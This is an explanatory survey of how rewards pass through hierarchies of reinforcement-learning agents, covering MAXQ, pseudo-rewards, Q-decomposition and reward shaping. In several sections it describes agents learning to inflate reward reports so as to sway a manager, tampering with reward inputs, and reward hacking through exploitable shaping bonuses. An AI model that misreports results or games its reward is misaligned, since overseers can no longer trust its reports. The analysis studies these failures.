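Suppose one middle agent directs workers A and B, and another directs B and C. If B reports its full reward to both, the top agent receives A's and C's rewards once and B's twice. A plan that earns B 4 and the others nothing is worth 4 to the team but 8 to the top agent. A plan that earns A and C 3 each is worth 6 to both. The top agent will choose the first plan, and the team will earn 4 instead of 6.

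In general, the top agent counts a worker's reward once for every path from that worker to the top. If each path splits between two superiors at three successive steps, the reward counts eight times. This does no harm if every worker has the same number of paths, because multiplying the total by the same number doesn't change the ranking of plans. If the numbers differ, each agent can divide its reward among its superiors so that the shares add up to one. Willis and colleagues impose the same rule on reward transfers, so that agents pass rewards around without creating or destroying any.

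### Sums and averages

Summing and averaging workers' rewards rank outcomes identically in a team of fixed size, but can rank them differently when a manager decides how many workers to use. Suppose three workers earn rewards of 5, 5 and 2. The third worker raises the sum from 10 to 12 but lowers the average from 5 to 4. A manager trained on the average would leave that worker idle, even though its contribution is useful.

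A sum can encourage the opposite mistake. If another worker earns a reward of 1 but uses electricity worth 2 that no agent's reward includes, the manager's sum rises by 1 while the true result falls by 1. A manager trained on the sum would keep adding such workers.

Averages also give extra weight to workers in small groups, as in the earlier case of a lone worker alongside a group of three. Each middle agent can avoid this by passing up its total and its number of workers, so the top agent divides only once. The choice also matters outside reward cascades, since *Hierarchical Message-Passing Policies for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* uses averages in its feudal design.

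### When does an agent gain by misreporting?

So far the communication function has been a fixed rule. If agents learn which reward to report, they may learn to report something false. According to Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, an agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event, as a means to reward, if it can cause the event and the event raises the reward it observes.

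In a cascade, an agent's own reward comes from the level below, so a false report to the level above does not raise it directly. The agent has an incentive to misreport only if the report changes the superior's behaviour in a way that raises the agent's own reward. Even then, the incentive depends on the details.

A manager that sends only signals can still provide such a path. Suppose robots A and B both want the same charger, which is worth 2 to A and 3 to B. If both go, they collide and lose 1 each, so each does best to follow the manager's signal about whose turn it is. If both report their rewards honestly, the manager learns to send B. If A instead reports a reward of 4 whenever it charges, the manager learns to send A. A then earns 2 instead of 0, and the team earns 2 instead of 3.

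A might not discover this trick. An algorithm such as PPO credits an action only with rewards from the same episode. If the manager changes its behaviour only through training between episodes, the benefit of a false report comes too late to reinforce it. The risk is greater if the manager also sees the reports and responds to them within the episode.

The manager may have an incentive to corrupt the reports too. If its signals affect what its workers report, it can raise its own reward by sending the signals that produce the most inflated reports. Everitt and colleagues distinguish tampering with the rule that computes a reward from tampering with the rule's inputs. A fixed sum keeps the agents from changing the reporting rule, but they could still distort its inputs, for example by blocking a sensor.

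### How much can a biased report convey?

Economists have studied a similar problem since *Strategic Information Transmission* (Sobel and Crawford, 1982), which models a well-informed sender who advises a receiver. The receiver then takes an action that affects both. The sender's bias is the difference between the actions the two would prefer. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) matches this bias to the misalignment between two agents' reward functions in reinforcement learning. Sobel and Crawford show that a biased sender reports only a range that contains the truth, and that communication can be more informative when the sender's and receiver's preferences are closer.

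In *Lecture 4*, from a course at MIT, Wolitzky (2024) gives an example that can be read as a worker reporting how much of a budget it needs. The true need is 0, 1/4, 1/2 or 3/4. The manager wants to give exactly that amount, but the worker wants 3/16 more, and each side's loss is the square of the difference between the amount given and the amount it wants. If the manager believed every report, the worker would not always report honestly, because a worker that needed 0 could claim to need 1/4 and end up 1/16 away from the amount it wanted instead of 3/16.

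The worker can still convey some information. If the four needs are equally likely, it can credibly report whether its need is zero or higher. The manager responds to "higher" with 1/2, the average of the three remaining possibilities. Even a biased worker that needs nothing would find 1/2 too much, so the worker has no reason to lie.

*The Algorithmic Advantage* (Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen, 2026) studies a model in which a Q-learning algorithm replaces the rational sender. When the sender and receiver have the same preferences, any stable result of learning in the baseline case achieves at least 98% of the benefit of full disclosure. When the sender is biased, learning never settles. In simulations, the biased sender used a single message for all high values and kept inflating its reports of lower ones, while the receiver kept adjusting. The messages stayed informative, and both sender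 and receiver did better than in the best equilibrium of the original model.

This encouraging result depends on a receiver that knows the sender's current policy and interprets each message accordingly. A manager in a cascade doesn't make this correction if it learns directly from the reported reward. Its algorithm treats a reported 4 as the quantity to maximise, even if a 4 from that sender really means 2.

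Payments can remove the incentive to lie. *Optimal Coordinated Planning Amongst Self-Interested Agents with Private State* (2012) considers taxi drivers who might misreport their location to get more fares. A central planner collects payments that make honest reporting each driver's best strategy, provided the other drivers are honest and the planner has correct models of them all. In the charger example, the planner could charge A the 3 that B misses out on. A would then end up with −1 if it lied and 0 if it reported honestly. However, a manager in TAG cannot use such payments because it cannot lower a worker's reward.

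### What happens as the hierarchy gets deeper?

Williamson (1967), in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*, used the gradual loss of control between levels to explain why firms cannot grow indefinitely. He measured control as the fraction of a superior's intentions that a subordinate effectively carries out. If this fraction is $a$ at every handover, a hierarchy with $n$ levels preserves $a^{n-1}$ of the original intent. At 90% per handover, 81% survives in a three-level hierarchy and 59% in a six-level one.

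The model assumes that every handover loses the same fraction, that losses accumulate and that no later level repairs them. *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability* (van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn, 2015) defends the assumption that losses accumulate and quotes Williamson's point that control loss occurs even when subordinates share their superiors' objectives. One reason is that people distort what they pass on. In an experiment Williamson cites, eighteen people each redrew the previous person's sketch, and a drawing of an owl ended up as a recognisable cat.

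Other economists argued that effective monitoring could correct such errors. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reject this because a copy cannot be more faithful than its original. Their argument holds for a chain in which each person sees only the previous copy. But a manager that can also check results in the real environment could use them to correct some errors.

A fixed sum passes up the exact total however deep the hierarchy is, so it doesn't lose 10% of the reward at each level. Williamson's model better fits other parts of a cascade, such as signals sent down, compressed messages sent up and any reward reports that agents learn.

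Even then, the size of the distortion matters less than whether it is the same across branches. If every agent inflates its report by 10%, five successive reports multiply each reward by about 1.61, but the ranking of plans stays the same. If only one branch inflates its reports, a plan there that really earns 7 appears to earn about 11.3 and beats an accurately reported plan worth 10.

Recent work applies the same arithmetic to language models. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calculates that a loss of 3% per handover compounds to about 14% over five agents and 26% over ten. These figures illustrate a model and were not measured. *Hallucination Cascade* (2026) instead allows factual errors to shrink, persist or grow as text passes from one agent to the next. Losses can also be much steeper than 3%. *Faithful, Not Corrective* (2026) cites a study by Ao and colleagues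 in which a delegated pipeline's accuracy collapsed within five stages.

### Can more interaction resolve a conflict?

Agents with different objectives may not reach a good result, even if they interact for a long time. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and Earle (2025) analyse a simple case of this in *Convergence Dynamics of Agent-to-Agent Interactions with Misaligned Objectives*. Two small transformer models take turns revising a shared estimate, each moving it a small step towards its own fixed target.

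The estimate settles between the two targets. In one dimension, if the agents W and U pull with strengths $\lambda_W$ and $\lambda_U$ and their targets are a distance $\Delta$ apart, then for very small steps their final errors are

$$\text{error}_W = \frac{\lambda_U}{\lambda_W + \lambda_U}\,\Delta, \qquad \text{error}_U = \frac{\lambda_W}{\lambda_W + \lambda_U}\,\Delta$$

Suppose W's target is 0 and U's is 10. If they pull equally hard, the estimate settles at 5. If W pulls three times as hard as U, the estimate settles at 2.5, leaving W with an error of 2.5 and U with one of 7.5. It stays there because each agent's step cancels the other's.

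With several dimensions, each agent can pull harder in some directions than in others, depending on the examples in its prompt. Cosentino and colleagues also show that an agent that knows the other's target and examples can design its own examples so that it reaches its target exactly and the other never does. They confirmed this in experiments with their small models and with GPT-5-mini. All of this work concerns linear regression, so it shows how a lasting error can arise but can't be used to predict the size of that error in a realistic hierarchy.

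Roles in a team of language models can conflict in a similar way. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a verifier that prioritizes its own goal of accepting only answers beyond doubt over the team's task. If its standard stays fixed, more rounds of review may only produce more rejections.

In the regression model, the error disappears when one agent stops pursuing a fixed target. Cosentino and colleagues let U choose a new temporary target at each turn, based on W's latest step and the examples in both prompts. U can then guide the estimate to W's target without being told the target, and W reaches it faster than it would alone.

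## What is lost when each level is optimal by its own measure?

A manager can receive a perfectly accurate reward and still get a poor result, because the levels below it decide how to do their parts. We can calculate the loss using MAXQ, a method described in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* (Dietterich, 1999). MAXQ divides a task into subtasks that call one another like subroutines. Each subtask learns its own policy, so we can treat it as an agent. The subtask that calls it is its parent.

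### A subtask's value becomes its parent's reward

Dietterich's main example is a taxi on a grid of 25 squares. The taxi must collect a passenger from one of four marked locations and deliver them to a marked destination. Every action has a reward of −1, and a successful delivery earns 20. The top task, Root, can call Get, which collects the passenger, or Put, which delivers them. Get and Put both call Navigate, which drives the taxi to a marked location one square at a time.

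When a subtask ends, control returns to its parent. The parent treats the whole subtask as a single action, and its reward for that action is the subtask's value, which is the total reward the environment is expected to give before the subtask ends. The value of calling subtask $a$ from parent $i$ in state $s$ therefore has two parts:

$$Q(i,s,a) = V(a,s) + C(i,s,a)$$

Here $V(a,s)$ is the value of subtask $a$. The completion function, $C(i,s,a)$, is the expected reward from the end of $a$ to the end of its parent $i$. $V(a,s)$ splits in the same way, and so on down to single actions such as moving north, whose value is their immediate reward.

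Suppose the passenger is one square north of the taxi and wants to go to a place seven moves away. The trip takes one move, a pickup, seven more moves and a putdown. These ten actions cost 10 and the delivery earns 20, so the state is worth 10. MAXQ stores this value in four pieces:

| Part of the trip | Where MAXQ stores it | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Moving north | Value of the action | −1 |
| Rest of Navigate (nothing) | Completion function of Navigate | 0 |
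| Rest of Get (the pickup) | Completion function of Get | −1 |
| Rest of Root (seven moves, the putdown and the delivery) | Completion function of Root | 12 |
| Whole trip | | 10 |

Navigate passes −1 up to Get, Get passes −2 up to Root, and Root adds 12. As in a TAG hierarchy with a fixed sum, every reward from the environment enters at the bottom and is counted once. But TAG agents pass up rewards they have already received, while a MAXQ subtask passes up a prediction of the total reward it will collect before it ends.

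### The nearer door

Any hierarchy rules out some policies. A policy is hierarchically optimal if it earns the highest total reward among the policies the hierarchy allows. It is recursively optimal if each subtask's policy is best by that subtask's own measure, given the policies of the subtasks below it. That measure is the environment's reward during the subtask plus a pseudo-reward, which the programmer sets for each state in which the subtask can end.

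Dietterich shows the difference with a maze of two rooms, connected by an upper and a lower door. A robot starts in the left room and must reach a goal in the right one, and every move gives a reward of −1. The subtask Exit ends when the robot leaves the left room, and GotoGoal then takes it to the goal. The goal is two moves from the far side of the upper door and six from the far side of the lower one, so the values of those two positions are −2 and −6. The programmer only wants Exit to get the robot out of the room, and so sets the pseudo-reward to 0 at both doors.

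Consider a cell that is four moves from the upper door and two from the lower one:

| | Upper door | Lower door |
|---|---|---|
| Reward on the way to the door | −4 | −2 |
| Reward from the door to the goal | −2 | −6 |
| Total for the whole task | −6 | −8 |
| Exit's measure with pseudo-rewards of 0 and 0 | −4 | −2 |
| Exit's measure with pseudo-rewards of −2 and −6 | −6 | −8 |

With pseudo-rewards of 0, Exit takes the lower door because reaching it earns −2, compared with −4 for the upper door. GotoGoal then follows the shortest path. Both subtasks are optimal by their own measures, but the robot earns −8 instead of −6. The upper door saves four moves later, so the lower door is better only from cells that are more than four moves closer to it than to the upper door.

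This happens even when each level reports accurately to the one above. Exit reports its true value of −2, and Root correctly computes a total of −8. But Root can only call Exit, not choose which door it uses. The error comes from Exit's measure, which ranks the doors in the opposite order from the global objective.

The loss can be much larger than two moves. In *Economic Hierarchical Q-Learning*, Schultink, Cavallo and Parkes (2008) add a limited fuel supply to a similar maze. The vehicle starts with five units of fuel, uses one per move and can refuel only in the left room. Each move with an empty tank adds an extra penalty of 10, and reaching the goal earns 10. The recursively optimal policy earns −50 because it leaves by the lower door without refuelling, since the penalties come only in the next room. The hierarchically optimal policy refuels, leaves by the upper door and earns 3.

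The journal version of the MAXQ paper shows that bad pseudo-rewards can make the loss arbitrarily large. Dietterich puts a penalty of $L$ on the square just before the upper door, so the best policy uses the lower door. But if the programmer sets a pseudo-reward of $-10L$ for the lower door, Exit will go through the penalty square, however large $L$ is. With pseudo-rewards of 0, Exit would avoid that square, since the penalty falls inside its own room.

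Even a hierarchically optimal policy can fall short of the best possible one. In another of Dietterich's experiments, the passenger changes destination with probability 0.3 soon after the taxi sets off. A taxi that has committed to driving to the old destination responds slowly. Performance reached the optimum when the program could choose again from the top of the hierarchy after every action instead of waiting for the current subtask to end. But this wouldn't help the robot in the maze, because Root can call only Exit in the left room, and Exit still ignores what lies beyond the doors.

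### How hard is it to find the right pseudo-rewards?

Pseudo-rewards of −2 and −6 fix the problem in the maze, as the last row of the table shows. Exit's measure then equals the total for the whole task, so the recursively optimal policy is also hierarchically optimal. But these are the values of the rest of the task under the best policy, which the system has not yet learned.

Dietterich describes two earlier attempts to compute these numbers. Dean and Lin (1995) start with guesses, solve every subtask, use the solution to improve the guesses, and repeat. In the maze, a first round with guesses of 0 gives the right values for the doors, because the best path through the right room doesn't depend on the left room. A second round sends the robot to the upper door. More rounds may be necessary when the value of each part depends on how the system solves the others. Dean and Lin proved that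 their method converges to a hierarchically optimal policy, but each round solves the whole hierarchy again, and this is not always faster than solving the original problem without a hierarchy.

Parr (1998) instead constructs a set of pseudo-reward functions for each subtask and computes the best policy under each one. This method can approximate the hierarchically optimal policy as closely as desired, but it requires solving a series of linear programs, and the time each takes grows with the number of states in the subtask.

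Dietterich used a much simpler rule in the MAXQ experiments. The pseudo-reward was 0 if the subtask ended in a state the programmer had marked as a goal, and a fixed penalty such as −100 if it ended anywhere else. This worked well on the problems tested, but it gives the same pseudo-reward to two doors that both count as goals, even if one is better for the overall task.

Dietterich also suggests adjusting pseudo-rewards during learning, so that each time a subtask ends, its pseudo-reward for that end state moves towards the parent's current estimate of the state's value. But if the subtask observes only part of the state, it can learn only an average. Suppose the goal is near the upper door in half the episodes and near the lower door in the other half, and Exit does not observe which. Each door is then worth −2 half the time and −6 the other half, so both average −4, and the robot goes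 back to taking the nearer door.

### Passing values down as well as up

Another solution is to include in each subtask's value the reward expected after the subtask ends. ALisp, a programming language for hierarchical learners, adds this as a third term to the two in MAXQ. This makes hierarchical optimality possible, but the new term can depend on almost anything in the environment, so it may take a lot of experience to learn.

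Marthi, Russell and Andre (2006), in *A Compact, Hierarchically Optimal Q-function Decomposition*, avoid learning this term directly. Each subtask learns how its choices affect the state it ends in, and the parent supplies the values of those end states. The subtask then needs to consider only the parts of the end state that matter to the parent and that its own choices can affect. For example, a taxi driver who owns shares may care about share prices, but can ignore them when deciding where to turn.

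Marthi and colleagues tested this on a taxi that chooses between passengers who pay different amounts. A recursively optimal learner too often chose higher-paying passengers going to remote places, because it did not account for where the taxi would be after the trip. Their algorithm learned a better policy, and performed slightly better during learning than an earlier algorithm that estimated the third term directly.

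Schultink and colleagues instead have a parent give its child a subsidy that depends on the state in which the child finishes. The parent subtracts this subsidy from its own reward. In the two-room maze, a subsidy of 4 for using the upper door would be enough to make Exit prefer it. From the cell in the table, the upper door would then be worth 0 to Exit and the lower door −2. They report that their algorithm found hierarchically optimal policies in experiments, but they have no proof that it always does. Later feudal designs base a worker's reward on the advantage of the policy above it. A manager in TAG can do neither, because it sends only signals.

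### Why pseudo-rewards must not travel upward

A pseudo-reward that improves a subtask's choices can still make the parent choose worse. Suppose Root can also call a subtask that takes the robot through a tunnel to the goal in seven moves. From the cell in the table, the route through the upper door takes only six. With pseudo-rewards of −2 and −6, Exit correctly chooses the upper door and values it at −6. If Exit passed this −6 up, Root would add −2 for the walk from the door to the goal, which the pseudo-reward had already counted. Root would then value the door route at −8 and choose the tunnel, at −7.

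The error comes from counting the last two moves twice. Dietterich writes that pseudo-rewards "contaminate" the values higher in the hierarchy. The full learning algorithm, MAXQ-Q, therefore keeps two completion functions for each subtask. The subtask makes its own choices using $\tilde{C}$, which includes the pseudo-reward $\tilde{R}$, while its parent gets values from $C$, which leaves it out.

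Suppose subtask $i$ calls $a$ in state $s$, and $a$ ends $N$ steps later in state $s'$. The algorithm first finds the best next action by the subtask's own measure:

$$a^* = \arg\max_{a'} \left[\tilde{C}(i,s',a') + V(a',s')\right]$$

It then moves both functions a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards their new targets:

$$\tilde{C}(i,s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,\tilde{C}(i,s,a) + \alpha\gamma^N\left[\tilde{R}_i(s') + \tilde{C}(i,s',a^*) + V(a^*,s')\right]$$

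$$C(i,s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,C(i,s,a) + \alpha\gamma^N\left[C(i,s',a^*) + V(a^*,s')\right]$$

The second update uses $a^*$ even if another action would have a higher value without the pseudo-reward, because the parent's estimate must reflect the subtask's actual behavior, which $\tilde{C}$ determines. In the tunnel example, $\tilde{C}$ leads Exit to the upper door, while $C$ gives Root the true value of −4. Root adds −2, gets −6 and correctly chooses the door over the tunnel.

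The same precaution applies when designers of a reward cascade give workers bonuses for reaching subgoals, because a manager that also learns from those bonuses may favour plans that produce more of them. Reward shaping, which adds rewards for intermediate steps, carries a similar risk even for a single agent.

### What MAXQ-Q guarantees

Dietterich proves that MAXQ-Q converges with probability 1 to a recursively optimal policy, even though all subtasks learn at the same time. The proof works upward from the subtasks that use only single actions. These can converge first because single actions have fixed average rewards. Their parents then have a stable problem to learn and can converge too. The proof requires the learner to keep trying every action while gradually favouring the best ones. TAG has no such guarantee, and Dietterich's proof does not carry over to it, because MAXQ-Q stores its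 values in tables and runs only one chain of subtasks at a time.

The proof also requires a fixed rule for breaking ties. Consider a cell that is three moves from each door. With pseudo-rewards of 0, Exit earns the same return through either door, but the whole task earns −5 through the upper door and −9 through the lower one. A recursively optimal policy can use either door from this cell. If Exit kept switching between them, the problem Root has to solve would keep changing.

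Dietterich explains in *State Abstraction in MAXQ Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* that a fixed order of preference among actions makes the recursively optimal policy unique. That policy can still be poor, because if the order favours the lower door, the robot will earn −9 from that cell every time.

### Subtasks that succeed forever

A subtask also needs a rule for when it has succeeded, and a careless rule can stop the system from finishing. Suppose the robot in the maze can now also move west. A programmer who defined Exit as leaving the left room might similarly define the right-room subtask to succeed when the robot either reaches the goal or leaves the room.

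Dietterich points out that the robot will then head for the nearest of the goal, the upper door and the lower door. After it enters by the upper door, the goal is two moves away, but the robot can leave again in one. It steps back into the left room, Root calls Exit, and it steps through the door again. Unless the robot starts from one of a few cells near the goal, this repeats forever. Each subtask succeeds in the fewest possible moves, but the total reward falls by 1 with every move.

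Root receives the correct reward of −1 each time, but it has no other subtask to call. The fix is to count the right-room subtask as successful only when the robot reaches the goal.

Dietterich had to avoid a similar mistake in a larger maze of hallways and intersections from Parr's earlier work. He required the hallway subtask to end at a different intersection from the one where it began. Without that condition, the robot would have learned to take one step back to where it started, since that was the easiest way to finish. Parr's method did not need the condition because its lower-level choices depend on the value of the whole task, and going back does not help reach the final goal.

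### What recursive optimality buys

Recursive optimality lets a subtask learn without information about why its parent called it. With pseudo-rewards of 0, Exit has the same best policy wherever the goal is, so the robot can learn to leave the left room once and reuse that skill for every goal in the right room. With pseudo-rewards of −2 and −6, Exit works better for one goal, but the robot would have to relearn it if the goal moved near the lower door.

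A subtask that ignores its context also has less to learn. In the taxi problem, Navigate needs only the taxi's position and its target, because whether the passenger is on board doesn't affect the route. By leaving out such irrelevant details, MAXQ can represent the whole problem with 632 stored values. A learner without a hierarchy needs 3,000, and MAXQ needs 14,000 if every subtask uses the whole state.

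The simplifications matter more for learning speed than the hierarchy does. On the taxi task with the changeable passenger, Dietterich found that MAXQ-Q with these simplifications needed about 40,000 actions to reach the best performance its hierarchy allowed. A learner without a hierarchy took roughly twice as long to reach the same level, but could then go on to the true optimum. Without the simplifications, MAXQ-Q was slower than the learner with no hierarchy.

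In another experiment, on a ten-by-ten grid, MAXQ-Q learned about three times as fast as a learner without a hierarchy. But that learner eventually needed about one move fewer per trip, even when MAXQ-Q could choose again from the top after every action. A designer might gladly accept that loss for faster learning. The −50 in Schultink and colleagues' fuel maze would be much harder to accept, especially since the same hierarchy allows a policy that earns 3.

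### Which level should receive a penalty?

Learning without context becomes difficult when a penalty depends on something that the subtask ignores. Dietterich considers a taxi with a fuel tank. Each move uses one unit of fuel, and running out before the delivery gives a reward of −20 and ends the episode. The Root task can call a new subtask, Refuel.

The amount of fuel shouldn't affect the route, so Navigate shouldn't need to observe it. But the −20 penalty arrives during an ordinary move, while Navigate is running. If Navigate doesn't observe the fuel level, it can't predict when the same move from the same square will bring the penalty.

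Dietterich has the programmer divide the reward between levels. Navigate learns from the penalty for each move, and Root learns from the penalty for running out of fuel, since Root can decide to refuel. In the TAG systems, by contrast, every reward goes to a bottom agent first. A manager would still receive the −20 penalty as part of its sum, but the worker driving at the time would receive it too.

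Dividing the reward works only if the level that receives the penalty can act to avoid it. In Schultink and colleagues' maze, the left-room subtask's policy determines whether the agent refuels. If only the top level received the penalty, that policy would have no incentive to refuel.

### Sub-agents that share every decision

MAXQ divides a task into subtasks that take turns. In Russell and Zimdars's Q-decomposition, the sub-agents instead share every decision through an arbitrator that adds up their values. As in the delivery robot example, these totals can be too high when the sub-agents use Q-learning.

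Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning*, trace the error to the order of two operations. Each sub-agent $j$ takes the best value it could get in the next state $s'$, and the arbitrator adds these up. But the arbitrator can take only one action, so it should add up the values first and then look for the best:

$$\sum_j \max_a Q_j(s',a) \;\ge\; \max_a \sum_j Q_j(s',a)$$

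The two sides are equal if one action is best for every sub-agent. Otherwise, the left side is larger, so states in which the sub-agents disagree look better than they are.

This can stop the system from acting. Suppose a robot can go to one of two goals or stay where it is. Each goal is worth 1 to a different sub-agent, and reaching either goal ends the episode. With a discount factor of 0.9, each sub-agent values staying at 0.9, because its estimate assumes the robot will go to that sub-agent's goal at the next step. The arbitrator adds the sub-agents' values, which gives 1.8 for staying and only 1 for going to either goal. It therefore chooses to stay. Because staying changes nothing, it makes the same choice at every step and earns nothing. Laroche and colleagues call such a state an attractor. With two equally valuable goals, it appears whenever the discount factor is above 0.5.

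Sarsa avoids the problem because it learns from the arbitrator's actual choices. In the example, the arbitrator stays again, so neither sub-agent reaches its goal. If each update fully replaces the old estimate, the total for staying shrinks by 10% each time, from 1.8 to about 0.96 after six updates. The arbitrator then goes to one of the goals.

The general argument is short. Let $a^*$ be the action that the arbitrator prefers in the next state. Each sub-agent updates its value by

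$$Q_j(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q_j(s,a) + \alpha\left[r_j + \gamma\, Q_j(s',a^*)\right]$$

All the sub-agents use the same $a^*$, which maximises the sum of their values. Adding up their updates therefore gives exactly the Q-learning update for a single agent trained on the total reward. Laroche and colleagues prove this for sub-agents that all observe the full state. If they observe only part of it, they cannot always predict what the arbitrator will do, and the guarantee no longer holds.

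Laroche and colleagues tested this harder case in Pac-Boy, a simplified version of Ms. Pac-Man. The player earns 1 for each fruit it eats and loses 10 when it touches a ghost. Each possible fruit location had its own sub-agent, which observed only the player's position and whether its fruit was still there. With a discount factor of 0.9, sub-agents that learned independently sent the player to the middle of the maze, where it stood still until a ghost came close.

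Lowering the discount factor to 0.4 gave nearly optimal play, because distant fruits then mattered too little to hold the player back. However, these short-sighted sub-agents did poorly when the researchers added random noise to the rewards. Sub-agents that tried to predict the arbitrator's choices also played almost optimally, even with a discount factor of 0.9, and coped much better with noise. They were not guaranteed to converge, but did in every experiment.

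## How do rewards for intermediate steps come to defeat the goal?

An agent that starts by acting at random may never reach a reward that comes only at the end of a task, so designers often reward progress along the way, a practice called reward shaping. Subgoal rewards serve the same purpose for the workers in a hierarchy and can fail in the same ways, as with the MAXQ robot that would step in and out of a doorway forever. The best-known cases involve single learners, whose failures are easier to trace.

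### Bonuses that a learner can collect repeatedly

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained a simulated rider to stay upright and reach a goal 1,000 metres away. In their first experiments, they rewarded the rider for driving towards the goal but did not penalise it for driving away. It learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

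Suppose the rider earns 1 point for each metre it moves closer to the goal and loses nothing for moving away. A lap with a radius of 30 metres takes it about 60 metres closer and then 60 metres back, earning it about 60 points. After 17 laps it has earned more than the 1,000 points available for riding straight to the goal, and it can keep circling for more.

If moving away carried a penalty equal to the reward for moving closer, the total for each lap would be zero. Better algorithms later made the shaping reward unnecessary. According to *Path Following and Stabilisation of a Bicycle Model* (2024), the 1998 system used one neural network to balance and another to steer, while researchers about 20 years later trained a single agent to do both without a shaping reward.

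In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) retell a similar case from robot soccer. Possession matters in soccer, so the designers rewarded a player for touching the ball. The player learned to stay next to the ball and vibrate, touching it as often as possible.

In *Evolving Team Darwin United*, Andre and Teller (1999) made such behaviour almost worthless through their scoring. They bred soccer teams by genetic programming, which recombines the programs of the teams that score best. They rewarded players for getting near the ball, kicking it, keeping it out of their own half, moving at all, scoring goals and winning, in increasing order of importance. Each item outweighed all the earlier ones combined, and the score for kicking had a fixed maximum, so a player could never make up for a missed goal by touching the ball more often.

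Once a team had learned to score, the minor items did not noticeably affect its ranking. At the 1998 RoboCup, an international robot soccer competition, the team finished in the middle of the field with a win, a draw and a loss.

This solution relies on scoring a whole match at once. Most reinforcement learners get a reward at every time step, and bonuses given at every step can add up without limit unless the system tracks what the learner has already received. The same applies to a bonus that encourages a language-model orchestrator to delegate work in parallel.

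### The robot arm that flipped a brick

Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, trained a simulated robot arm to pick up a Lego brick and stack it on another. They tried several versions of the reward. The arm could earn 0.125 for reaching the brick, 0.25 for grasping it and 1 for stacking it. The fullest version added rewards that rose smoothly as the gripper approached the brick and as the brick approached its place on the stack.

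| What the arm earned rewards for | Result when both bricks started on the table |
|---|---|
| Stacking | No progress |
| Grasping and stacking | Learned to grasp, but very slowly |
| Reaching, grasping and stacking | Learned to grasp much sooner, but got no further |
| All three, plus the smooth rewards | Learned the full task |

While designing these rewards, Popov and colleagues ran into several unexpected failures. In one, the arm flipped the brick over because the grasping reward used the wrong reference point on the brick. Flipping the brick can raise a point on it without the arm picking it up. In the published version, the arm earns the grasping reward only if the brick is at least 3 centimetres above the table, which is possible only if the arm is holding it.

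In another failure, the arm grasped the brick but did not stack it, because letting go ended the grasping reward before the stacking reward began. Suppose 100 time steps remain and the arm earns 0.25 per step for holding the brick, for a total of 25. If placing the brick takes five steps and a stacked brick earns 1 per step, a successful stack earns 95, while a dropped brick earns nothing. Letting go is worthwhile only if it succeeds more than about 26% of the time. Early in training, the arm will succeed less often than that, so training reinforces holding on.

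Unlike the bicycle reward, this one ranks the outcomes correctly, since a skilled arm would earn almost four times as much by stacking as by holding on. But the learner has to give up a reliable reward before it has the skill to earn the larger one, so it can get stuck even when the best policy under the reward is the intended one.

Popov and colleagues also made the task easier by changing where the learner started. They ran a trained controller for a random number of steps and then let the learner take over, so some episodes began with the brick almost in place. The arm then learned the full task from the stacking reward alone, within a million time steps, or less than an hour on 16 simulated robots. This method leaves no intermediate rewards to exploit, but it requires a human demonstrator or a controller that can do at least part of the task.

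### Rewards for progress that cancel around a loop

Ng and colleagues found a general way to add rewards for progress without changing which policy is best. The designer gives each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, which is higher for more promising states. Moving from $s$ to $s'$ then earns the bonus

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

on top of the ordinary reward. With a discount factor of 1, the bonus is simply the change in potential. Around a loop from $s_1$ through $s_2$ and $s_3$ back to $s_1$, the bonuses add up to

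$$[\Phi(s_2)-\Phi(s_1)] + [\Phi(s_3)-\Phi(s_2)] + [\Phi(s_1)-\Phi(s_3)] = 0.$$

The learner gains nothing by going around a loop of any length, because each potential is added once and subtracted once. Similarly, a hiker who returns to the starting point has climbed as far as they have descended.

*Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides on this work (Klassen, 2016), gives an example with four positions in a row, followed by a goal. Each move between positions has a reward of −1, and the final step to the goal has a reward of 100. In one version, the designer adds 3 to the reward for every move forward. In another, the four positions have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, and the goal also has a potential of 9.

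| | No bonus | 3 for each move forward | Change in potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| One move forward | −1 | 2 | 2 |
| One move back | −1 | −1 | −4 |
| One move forward and one back | −2 | 1 | −2 |
| Straight from the first position to the goal | 97 | 106 | 106 |

With the simple bonus, the learner earns 1 each time it moves forward and back, so without discounting it can collect unlimited reward by repeating this and never reaching the goal. With the potential-based bonus, it loses 2 per round trip, the same as with no bonus.

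Discounting can hide the problem with the simple bonus. At a discount factor of 0.99, going straight to the goal is worth about 103 and moving back and forth forever about 51, so the bonus does no harm. At 0.999, going straight to the goal is worth about 106 and moving back and forth about 501, so the agent does better by never reaching the goal.

A bonus that is harmless at the bottom of a hierarchy can therefore be harmful at the top. In the three-level TAG systems, the top agent makes one decision for every four environment steps. If such an agent received all of a worker's rewards in this example and discounted them by a factor of 0.99 per decision, going straight to the goal would take one decision and be worth 106, while moving back and forth would earn 2 per decision and be worth 200. The manager's training would then favour signals that keep the worker moving back and forth, even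 though the worker's own training would favour the goal.

### Why the best policy stays the same

With a discount factor below 1, the bonuses along a path still cancel once we include the discounting. Over $T$ steps from $s_0$ to $s_T$, their discounted total is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\left[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

If the episode ends in a state with zero potential, or runs long enough that $\gamma^T$ becomes negligible, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. The learner cannot change its starting state, so the bonus changes every policy's return by the same amount.

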